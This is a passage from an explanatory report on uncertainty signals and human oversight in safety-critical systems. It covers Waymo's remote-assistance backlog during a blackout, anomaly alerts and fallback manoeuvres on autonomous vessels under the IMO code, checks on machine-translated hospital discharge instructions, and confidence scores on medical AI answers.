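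- **Backlog after 10 minutes:** (50 − 20) × 10 = 300 requests
- **Wait for the last car in the queue:** 300 / 20 = 15 minutes

Even if new requests fell to 15 a minute after the spike, staff would reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need another hour to clear it. Enough extra staff to handle 50 requests a minute during the spike would stop the queue from growing, but 300 cars would still be waiting, and the last of them would wait six minutes.

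A real queue could be shorter, because many cars resolve their own questions while they wait, or worse, if stopped cars block others that then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also warns that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

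This was speculation by Smith, who also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every recommendation. Waymo's later explanation supports an overload but does not show how well the company managed the queue.

### The cost of waiting

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

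The overload also affected the phone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He seems right about the immediate cause, but the cars' software also contributed by sending so many questions, and Waymo has since changed it.

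A car's behavior while it waits for help is just as important. Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop meanwhile would properly count as Level 4, the level at which no human driver has to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better classification. This matters in practice because a car that can get out of the way can wait 15 minutes for an answer without blocking an ambulance.

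Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began sending cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross unlit traffic signals "more decisively", presumably with fewer questions. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. At the March hearing, the company described a system for prioritising operational problems but declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

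Fewer questions will shorten the queue, but they also remove a human check from some crossings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake at a dark signal, which Waymo has not published. If agents almost always told the car to go, the checks added delay and very little safety.

Another remedy is to limit the number of cars on the road. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Reducing the number of cars would help most before a queue forms, since it doesn't answer the questions already waiting.

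### What the Senate inquiry found

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. His office published its findings in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines those findings with the companies' own letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent, excluding the time an agent needs to think.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay |
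|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | US | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | US | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | About half US, half Philippines | 150 ms from US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | US | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office criticised the lack of a common standard for delay and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold matters for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but much less for an agent who answers a question. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", most of which must be spent assigning the request, looking at the scene and replying.

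The office also asked whether a slow connection had given the Austin agent outdated information. This is possible, but an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the error, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The office also asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence. That is a reasonable question about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need only a local licence, but the Austin agent was in Michigan, so a foreign licence probably wasn't the problem.

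Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. This ratio may be adequate when cars have unrelated problems at different times. But a blackout causes hundreds of cars in one city to send requests at the same moment, so a company can't rely on average demand to decide how many agents it needs.

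All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its internal operating procedures and details of any crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, calling them confidential business information. It argued that the number of requests is a poor guide to its system's performance, because cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to measuring autonomy by the raw number, but outsiders can't judge the risk of another backlog without knowing how many requests arrive and how many still need an answer.

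### Whether an agent who answers is driving

Waymo describes an agent's advice as one additional input. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He argues that an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without access to the steering or brakes. In his view, a Waymo car could arguably count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it asks for help.

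Level 2 is an awkward fit, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake, and a Waymo agent does neither. But the Austin incident supports Koopman's main point, since the agent had no pedals and one word was apparently enough to send the car past the bus. Companies should therefore test their agents' answers as carefully as any other part of the system that can cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

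### No published user study of the prompts

No company appears to have published a user study of its prompts, and none of the seven replies to Markey mentions one. In 2025, Waymo commissioned an audit of its remote assistance from the certification organisation TÜV SÜD. The auditors examined training and daily operations and confirmed that they followed an industry best practice. Such an audit can establish that agents receive the right training, but it doesn't measure how often they misread a question like the one in Austin, or whether different wording would help.

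Waymo probably has much of the data it would need. It logs every interaction, trains agents on replays of real events and scores them on correctness and handling time. Those two scores can conflict, since an agent who rewinds the video to check for flashing lights will take longer than one who glances at the screen and answers "No". Waymo decertifies agents immediately for mistakes, which should discourage careless answers, but it has not published how often its agents are wrong.

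## Alerts about unusual scenes on vessels and vehicles

A robotaxi that requests help interpreting traffic cones has at least detected that it might be wrong. In other scenes, a system gets no such sign. When divers are working under water, a blue and white flag on a boat or buoy warns other vessels to slow down and stay well clear. An autonomous vessel may correctly detect the buoy, the flag and the open water, and still pass as close as it would to any other buoy. Its confidence scores can all be high because these detections are correct, but it could hit the divers, whom its camera can't see below the surface.

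Collision-avoidance software for ships works with positions, speeds and traffic rules. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't interpret flags or keep-out lines. Road vehicles have similar trouble. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that stopped for real but inactive traffic lights carried as cargo on the back of a maintenance truck.

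Semantic anomaly signals are meant for unusual scenes. Loukas and colleagues trace the approach to Elhafsi and colleagues (2023), who turned camera images into text and had a language model look for misleading combinations of objects. Because large models are too slow and computationally demanding to run on every image, Sinha and colleagues (2024) then split the work between a fast monitor and a slower model that reasons about the scene. Christensen and colleagues adapted this two-stage method for vessels and named the second stage Semantic Lookout.

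### How the fast monitor raises an alert

The monitor compares what the camera sees now with a store of ordinary scenes:

1. In advance, GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), describes each of 1,000 ordinary images in one sentence about what matters for navigation. A second model turns each sentence into an embedding.
2. At sea, the same two models produce an embedding e for the current image.
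3. The monitor finds the stored embedding most similar to e and computes the anomaly score s = 1 − (highest cosine similarity).
4. If s is above a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alert.

The researchers set τ by scoring each ordinary image against the other 999 and choosing the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed, which was 0.2375. If the closest stored scene has a similarity of 0.90, the score is 0.10 and no alert goes off. If the similarity is 0.70, the score is 0.30 and the alert goes off.

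In a small test, the monitor flagged all ten artificial anomalies, such as a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten anomalies tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The false alarms are a bigger concern. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds, so at 4% it would flag 72 to 144 ordinary images an hour. Consecutive images look alike, so these would probably cluster into fewer separate alarms, but still a lot for one vessel. The score measures how unusual a scene is, not how dangerous, so the false alarm rate could also rise in an unfamiliar harbour.

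The monitor can also miss a hazard that GPT-4o leaves out of its sentence. If the sentence mentions only "a buoy near a dock", the embedding will look ordinary. This could easily happen with the diver flag. When Christensen and colleagues tested how well models understood hazards, GPT-4o averaged 0.89 out of 1 for fires but only 0.39 for diver flags.

### How Semantic Lookout chooses a manoeuvre

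After an alert, the vessel has to do something until a person takes over. Stopping isn't always safe, for instance near a fire, so Semantic Lookout gives a vision-language model a short list of options:

1. A segmentation model marks which pixels in the camera image are water.
2. The software draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of something else.
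3. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths on the image. Option 0 is to hold position.
4. The vision-language model receives this image and a prompt that tells it to prefer option 0 when uncertain. It returns one number, a confidence from 0 to 1, and three short texts on what it sees, why that matters and what to do.
5. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

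If the model returns no usable answer, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator. The model can't select a path across a dock as long as the water mask is correct. However, it chooses a path only once, from a single forward view, so it can't react if a diver surfaces on that path or pick an escape route behind the vessel.

### What the international code requires

Christensen and colleagues designed the system around a draft code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) gives July 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in 2032. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast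 Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), so the five-metre ferry in the Semantic Lookout study is too small to fall under it.

The adopted text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, contains several provisions that matter here:

- **Detection:** an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for.
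- **Fallback:** a ship that leaves its overall operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state.
- **Notification:** the ship should be able to notify the crew and remote operators when it does so.
- **Override:** people should be able to take control immediately, by means that are independent of the system they override.
- **Voyage plan:** the system should not be able to change the plan without the master's approval.

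Semantic Lookout follows most of this closely, since its manoeuvres are short and do not change the voyage plan. When an operator first moves the joystick to override the autopilot, the software adds the operator's command at half strength to the autopilot's command, then shifts to full manual control over a set period. This smooths the handover, but an approving authority might question whether the override is immediate or independent.

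The code also calls for operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation and assume control, but doesn't define ample time in seconds. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee deferred the proposal to an experience-building phase, in which governments and industry will report how the voluntary code works in practice.

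### Understanding 40 harbour scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested the second stage on 40 harbour scenes. Ten showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The flags and people were real. An image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs, which may have made them easier to spot.

GPT-5 graded the models' descriptions against answers written by people. Half of the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for suggesting a suitable action. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.87, at both its medium and high reasoning settings, which took 30 and 59 seconds respectively. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.83 in under six seconds. Scores for diver flags alone were much lower, at 0.59 for GPT-5 on medium, 0.62 for GPT-5 on high and 0.53 for GPT-4.1.

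Some of the worst answers still sounded sensible. Models that mistook the flag for an ordinary marker often advised the vessel to slow down or keep clear, which is reasonable in almost any harbour. An operator who reads this advice could assume the model understood the scene, and may not look for divers.

### Agreement with human judgement

In the second test, at least 11 people judged the numbered options for each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of these people accepted it. The researchers asked each model three times and used the majority choice, or option 0 if there was no majority. The table shows the number of scenes in which each model's choice was acceptable, with two simple rules for comparison.

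| Scenes with an acceptable choice | GPT-5, low reasoning | Always hold position | Always go furthest right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diver flag (of 10) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water (of 10) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Fire (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Sign (of 10) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All (of 40) | 27 | 18 | 20 |

GPT-5 with low reasoning did best of the 21 model configurations, though its total is probably slightly inflated because the researchers picked the winner using the same 40 scenes. Most of its advantage over the "go right" rule came from signs. For diver flags and people in the water, where understanding the scene should matter most, the rule was acceptable slightly more often. Across all 40 scenes, however, GPT-5 picked one of the raters' favourite options in 19, and the rule did so in only five.

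A model that described a scene well didn't necessarily choose a good action either. GPT-4.1 had one of the better scores for understanding, but its results exactly match those of the "hold position" rule for all four types of scene, so it probably chose to hold position nearly every time. The prompt encouraged this, but raters found holding position acceptable in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes.

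Agreement with raters is also a limited measure of safety, because the raters saw the same single image as the model and both would have missed a hazard outside it.

### Distance from fires

In simulations of the ten fire scenes, GPT-5's choices increased the distance between vessel and fire by an average of 3.5 metres after 60 seconds. Keeping course reduced it by 4.3 metres, going right reduced it by 2.9 metres, and holding position left it unchanged.

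Much of GPT-5's gain comes from one scene, where the vessel's distance from the fire grew by 19.5 metres. The gain in the other nine scenes averaged about 1.7 metres, and in at least one scene the vessel ended up 0.9 metres closer to the fire. The simulation also used a stationary fire and a vessel starting from rest, and it left out the roughly 16 seconds that GPT-5 needs to answer.

### The harbour run and the five operators

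The team then ran the system five times on a real research ferry, with a diver flag on a blue buoy. A person raised each alert by hand, so the runs didn't test whether the monitor would notice the flag. GPT-5 with medium reasoning chose a path in about 30 seconds, the ferry began to follow it, and an operator on shore then took over and steered to a dock. In the run the study describes in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy.

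These runs also served as a study of the handover interface. None of the five participants had driven a boat remotely before, and three had never driven one at all. They had to imagine they were in charge of several ferries. Each sat down at the controls once the ferry had started its manoeuvre, thought aloud while taking over, and answered questions afterwards.

All five identified the anomaly to some extent and docked safely. But several couldn't tell whether the system was already steering or only making a suggestion. They found the explanations too long to read during the manoeuvre, and had to divide their attention between separate camera and map screens. Many missed the marker on the map that showed where and when the system had detected the hazard. They asked for the hazard and the planned path to appear in the camera picture.

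A study this small is good at finding common problems. If a problem affects 30% of operators, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five people will run into it. The confusion about who was steering is therefore a valuable finding, because an operator who thinks the vessel is waiting for permission may react too late or work against the vessel.

Five successes in a row are too few to show how often handovers succeed, because they would happen about one time in 20 even if 45% of all handovers failed. The participants all said the system was more useful than having no guidance, but none of them tried the task without the system. They also knew that an anomaly was coming and that they would have to take control. The study included no false alarms or deliberately wrong explanations, so it provides no evidence on overreliance.

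### Supervising several vessels with little time

Alerts like these are supposed to let one person supervise several vessels. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024) in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Takeovers also depended on whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and short deadlines had a worse effect when operators lacked decision support.

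Twenty seconds is longer than the seven seconds that drivers get in many car experiments, but a remote operator may have been watching another vessel. Christensen and colleagues also cite early results from automated inland vessels, where taking over could require more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A survey on merchant ships suggested that it can take minutes to reach the controls and regain situation awareness.

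The model's response time uses up part of the same period. With a 20-second deadline, an explanation that arrives after six seconds leaves the operator 14 seconds to read it and act, one that arrives after 16 seconds leaves four, and one that takes 30 seconds comes too late. The operator should therefore get the alert as soon as the monitor raises it, with the explanation to follow. The vessel also needs a default action in the meantime, because at the ferry's normal speed of two knots it would travel about 31 metres in 30 seconds.

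A good fallback manoeuvre could give an operator more time to respond, but false alarms would take up that time. At the rate in the small test, the monitors on ten ferries would together flag at least 720 ordinary images an hour. Under the IMO code, alert systems should keep the number of alerts low, and a remote operations centre approved for one ship may need its approval reviewed if it adds a second. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions, and their own study used only one vessel.

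### Different scores for the same road scene

Loukas and colleagues tested the reasoning stage on 12 real road scenes that had caused autonomous vehicles to fail. An object detector turned each image into a text description. Four language models then classified the scene as normal or anomalous and gave a confidence score. The table shows five of the scenes, with scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
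|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of cyclists on the back of a vehicle | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Salt lines that look like lane markings | 85% | 15% | 70% | 86% |
| Printed stop signs on a truck | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Printed picture of a road, blocking the real one | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |

With an alert threshold of 50%, the models would have flagged between eight and 11 of the 12 scenes. However, the test was made much easier by including phrases written for these anomalies among those the detector could match to an image, such as "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". Loukas and colleagues also report no results for normal scenes, so a model that answered 90% every time would have flagged all 12 anomalies without its false alarms being counted.

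The meaning of the numbers isn't even obvious. Loukas and colleagues treat Mixtral's 5% as a verdict of "anomaly" that the model gave with low confidence, but an operator who sees "anomaly: 5%" would probably conclude that the scene is almost certainly normal. Scores such as 85.71%, which Llama gave for the salt lines, also look more precise than they are.

The four models are well behind current ones, and newer models may agree more often. But replacing one model with another could still change the scale of the scores. An operator who has learned that 80% is serious and 60% is routine would then have to relearn the scale, possibly without knowing that it had changed.

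Operators are therefore better off without these raw numbers. The software can use the score to decide when to raise an alert. Engineers set the threshold on recorded scenes from the same kind of vehicle and check it after every model change. The alert should name what the system has found and where, such as "Stop signs printed on the truck ahead", so that the operator can check it against the camera picture. If a display shows a percentage, developers first need to test whether it is well calibrated and whether it separates dangerous scenes from harmless ones.

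The same goes for the numbers in the vessel system. An anomaly score of 0.30 is above the monitor's threshold, but an operator could easily read it as a 30% chance of danger. Semantic Lookout's model also gives a confidence with every manoeuvre it chooses, but the study doesn't report whether that confidence was higher for the manoeuvres that raters found acceptable. The raters' judgements on the 40 scenes would make this easy to check.

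## Machine translation of hospital discharge instructions

A remote operator can check an alert against the camera picture, but a physician usually can't read the Chinese discharge instructions they give a patient, and the patient often doesn't know what the English said. If a fluent sentence contains the wrong dose, neither has a reason to question it, and the patient may take that dose at home for a week.

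In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 physicians. When writing discharge instructions, 17% used Google Translate about once a month and another 14% used it more often. The physicians then took part in an experiment on two signals that might help them, quality estimation and back-translation.

### How the two signals work

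Quality estimation works on translations much as it does on received messages, using a trained model to score the text without a reference version. The model learns from human quality ratings of machine translations, and at runtime it receives both the English sentence and its new translation. The experiment used COMET-QE, whose scores run from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning better than average. The interface then turns the score into a label that a physician can understand, such as "consistent with the source".

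Back-translation returns the text to the physician's language:

1. The system translates the English into Chinese.
2. The same system, or another one, translates the Chinese back into English without access to the original.
3. The physician compares the two English versions.

The table shows four invented Spanish translations of "Take one tablet once a day for seven days" and how each signal might respond.

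| What the patient reads | Quality estimation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Take one tablet." | Low score, error caught | "Take one tablet." Error caught |
| "Take one tablet once a day for seven weeks." | High score, error missed | "… for seven weeks." Caught if the physician reads closely |
| "Take one tablet eleven a day for seven days." | Perhaps a low score for odd wording | "Take one tablet once a day for seven days." Error hidden |
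| "Take one tablet once a day for seven days." | High score, correctly accepted | "Take a pill one time in the day during seven days." Physician may reject a good translation |

In the third row, the system left the English word "once" untranslated. "Once" is Spanish for eleven, so the patient sees an instruction that could cause an overdose. When the system translated the sentence back, it treated "once" as English, so the version the physician sees matches the original perfectly.

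Using a different system to translate back into English may not help, because any good translation model is likely to produce "once a day" in a sentence about tablets, even if the Spanish is wrong. A person who has never seen the original English is less likely to correct the error while translating. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) used professional translators in this way to check spoken translations. But a hospital that has a translator available could ask them to check the Spanish directly.

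### The 2023 experiment with physicians

Mehandru and colleagues took 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge notes and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They deliberately chose complex sentences and words with several meanings. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate, meaning it conveyed the English correctly, and rated its clinical risk on five levels from insignificant to life-threatening. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as moderate risk or worse.

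None of the 65 participants knew Chinese. They judged all 28 translations first without a signal and then again with one, which was a quality label for 30 physicians and a back-translation by Google Translate for the other 35. In both rounds, they decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. They were to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to disregard lawsuits and regulations.

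The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/S) Σ ± c/5

S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence. The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowers the score five times as much as a very hesitant one. The results below appear to be percentages, with a maximum of 100.

| | Quality estimation | Back-translation |
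|---|---|---|
| CWA without the signal | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| CWA with the signal | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Correct on two antibiotics and their doses (high risk) | 53% | 94% |
| Correct on "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" (high risk) | 37% | 91% |
| Correct on epilepsy medication (life-threatening risk) | 80% | 97% |
| Confidence in using the system at work (1–5) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Someone who confidently handed out every translation would have scored 7, and physicians without a signal did little better. Quality estimation significantly improved their overall reliance. Back-translation did not, but the group that used it was much better at withholding the riskiest translations.

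The back-translation group did worse than the other group on adequate translations, so part of its success with dangerous ones may have come from general caution. Clumsy back-translations give physicians a reason to refuse good translations as well as bad ones. In one example, a sentence telling a patient that they had passed out after staff placed an IV was back-translated as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". A physician can't tell from this whether the Chinese is wrong or only the back-translation.

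All participants first judged the sentences without a signal, so some of the improvement with quality estimation could come from judging them a second time. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the back-translation group also judged the sentences twice and hardly improved.

The experiment's mix of sentences matters more. Nearly a third of the translations carried at least moderate risk, whereas an earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Google Translate's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones. If errors were rarer, needless refusals would count more against back-translation. Both systems in the experiment are also several years old.

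### Error highlights and question tables

After the experiment, the physicians said they would most like to know whether a translation was correct, where its errors were and what kind of medical error each one was. Newer signals are meant to show where the errors are.

For *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of them safe to share. They decided first without help and then with one of four signals:

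| Signal | Correct decisions with the signal | Changed a right decision to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Short explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The highlights were the only signal that didn't improve decisions significantly, probably because they marked words that participants couldn't read. When the software found no errors, the screen displayed "AI did not detect any errors", which could easily reassure someone when the software had missed one.

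In the question table, described in *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model writes questions about the English original, then answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. For our example, it might ask "How long should the patient take the tablets?" and get "seven days" from the original and "seven weeks" from the back-translation. The physician can then see which detail changed without comparing two paragraphs.

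The table's advantage over plain back-translation was not significant, and the group that received it already had the best confidence-weighted accuracy before seeing any signal. The table also depends on good back-translations being unlikely to mask errors. If "once" is mistranslated but comes back as "once", both answers will be "once a day" and the table will show a match.

Highlights may be more useful to someone who reads both languages. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight German radiologists corrected radiology reports that the translation service DeepL had translated into English. In one error, DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening, usually of bone, as "multiple sclerosis".

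The researchers trained a model on these corrections to predict which short passages a radiologist would change. Its AUC was a moderately good 0.73 for passages that at least six of the eight had corrected. They haven't yet tested whether the highlights help reviewers catch more errors or work faster.

### How often clinical translations go wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 real instruction sets from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators scored them in 148 sections without knowing which were machine translations. The table shows the share of sections with at least one error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

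| | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instruction sets, machine | Whole instruction sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One translation turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube". The professional translators' error rates are also surprisingly high, so their work isn't a perfect standard. The columns for whole sets matter most to patients, because they take home the complete instructions. These columns also show how a modest error rate per section adds up across a set.

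The hospital used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a specialised translation model, partly because its informatics staff feared that a large language model might invent content. Studies of language models have found fewer errors, at least in common languages:

- **Spanish:** Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 sets of instructions. Reviewers flagged one, for its word for "concussion", and then judged it acceptable. With no unacceptable translation in 100, the true rate could still be about 3%.
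- **Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese:** In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors in 12 translations. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each had such errors in three of 12.
- **Russian:** *Beyond translation* (2026), a review, cites a study in which GPT-4 translated about 89% of sentences accurately and Google Translate about 80%, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets.

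Newer models probably do better, but the evidence for them is less direct. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 patient-education documents in eight languages. They translated the output back into English and compared its embeddings with those of the original, much like the anchor check for semantic links. Average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every model, with no significant difference between widely used languages and Tagalog or Haitian Creole.

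Nobody reviewed those translations for errors, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that became "take". Professional translations of the same documents scored only 0.92 to 0.94. Two of the models scored higher, probably because literal translations survive back-translation better, not because the models outperform professionals. Back-translating with a different model barely changed the scores, but both models could have corrected the same translation errors, leaving them undetected.

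### Whether a sentence score can show clinical severity

A quality score is a weak indicator of how dangerous an error is. In the physician experiment, COMET-QE gave its best label to two of the nine translations with moderate or higher risk. Five of the nine, including both high-risk sentences in the results above, got the middle label, which meant that the translation kept most of the meaning, though the lost part could still be the dose. Only 53% and 37% of physicians with quality labels judged the two high-risk translations correctly, compared with 80% for the life-threatening translation, which was garbled and got the lowest label.

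A stricter rule would stop more of the risky translations, but also more of the adequate ones. Physicians who withheld everything below the best label would have stopped seven of the nine risky translations and five of the 15 adequate ones. At these rates, if 80 of 1,000 sentences had risky translations and 920 had adequate ones, the rule would stop about 62 of the risky translations and 307 of the adequate ones.

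These models learn to predict general quality, but a small change in wording can be clinically harmless, such as "pill" for "tablet", or potentially harmful, such as "weeks" for "days". *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that automatic measures didn't penalise missing crucial information as heavily as people did. For transcripts of conversations with patients, *WER is Unaware* (2025) found that no type of text measure reliably reflected clinical impact.

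The radiologists in the study by Seibold and colleagues hardly agreed when they rated whole reports from 1 to 5 (Krippendorff's α was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their corrected texts were much more alike, partly because they all started from the same translation. When one poor rating was enough to mark a report for review, no automated method was significantly better than chance at finding those reports. When at least two radiologists had to rate a report poorly, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 reached AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77, but only eight of the 30 reports met that standard.

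Weighting errors by severity, as in the air traffic research, could make a quality score more relevant. A simpler safeguard uses the English original, which the physician can read. Software could pick out every English sentence that contains a drug, a dose or a "do not" and require a closer check of its translation, however high the quality score.

### The requirement for human review

In the US, an uncertainty signal can't replace human review for most machine-translated discharge instructions. The federal rule (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Instructions with medication doses would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

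The rule is hard to follow when a patient is ready to leave before a translator is available. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language, so without machine translation, these patients often get instructions in English.

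Guidance from the US health department, which Anyaegbuna and colleagues quote, allows staff in urgent situations to use a machine translation first and have a qualified translator check it "as soon as practicable". The signals could be most useful in these situations. Back-translation or a question table could help the physician decide what to hand over immediately, and highlights could show the translator where to start. The patient may already have taken several doses by the time the translator finds an error, so the hospital also needs a reliable way to reach them in their own language.

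## Confidence scores on AI answers given to clinicians

When a physician asks a language model for a drug dose, a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right one. Looking up every answer uses up much of the time the model saved. A confidence score is supposed to show physicians which answers to check.

Software can obtain a confidence score in three ways. It can read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the model how confident it is. It can also ask the model the same question several times and compute the semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

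### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score. If the model gives the K options raw scores ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, the probability of option k is

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ exp(ℓ_j)

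Token probability is harder to interpret for free text because a model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. It may assign a low probability to both "Give 5 mg once a day" and "5 mg daily" even if it would recommend that dose every time.

Stated confidence is simpler because it only requires prompting the model for a number from 0 to 100. This method works with any model, and clinicians can understand the number immediately, but the model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer.

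*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability for nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models tended to state a confidence above 80 whether they were right or wrong. Token probability had the higher AUC for every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

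The table scales the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, to 1,000 answers. The software flags an answer if its confidence score is below the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| GPT-4o, per 1,000 answers | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 110) | 81 | 96 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 890) | 303 | 187 |
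| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 21% | 34% |

With token probability, a physician would have about 100 fewer answers to check and would still catch more errors. The figures in both columns are probably slightly too good, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to test them.

However, token probabilities aren't always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, couldn't get them for GPT-5. A hospital using such a model has to use the model's stated confidence or ask it the same question repeatedly.

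### Stated confidence in newer models

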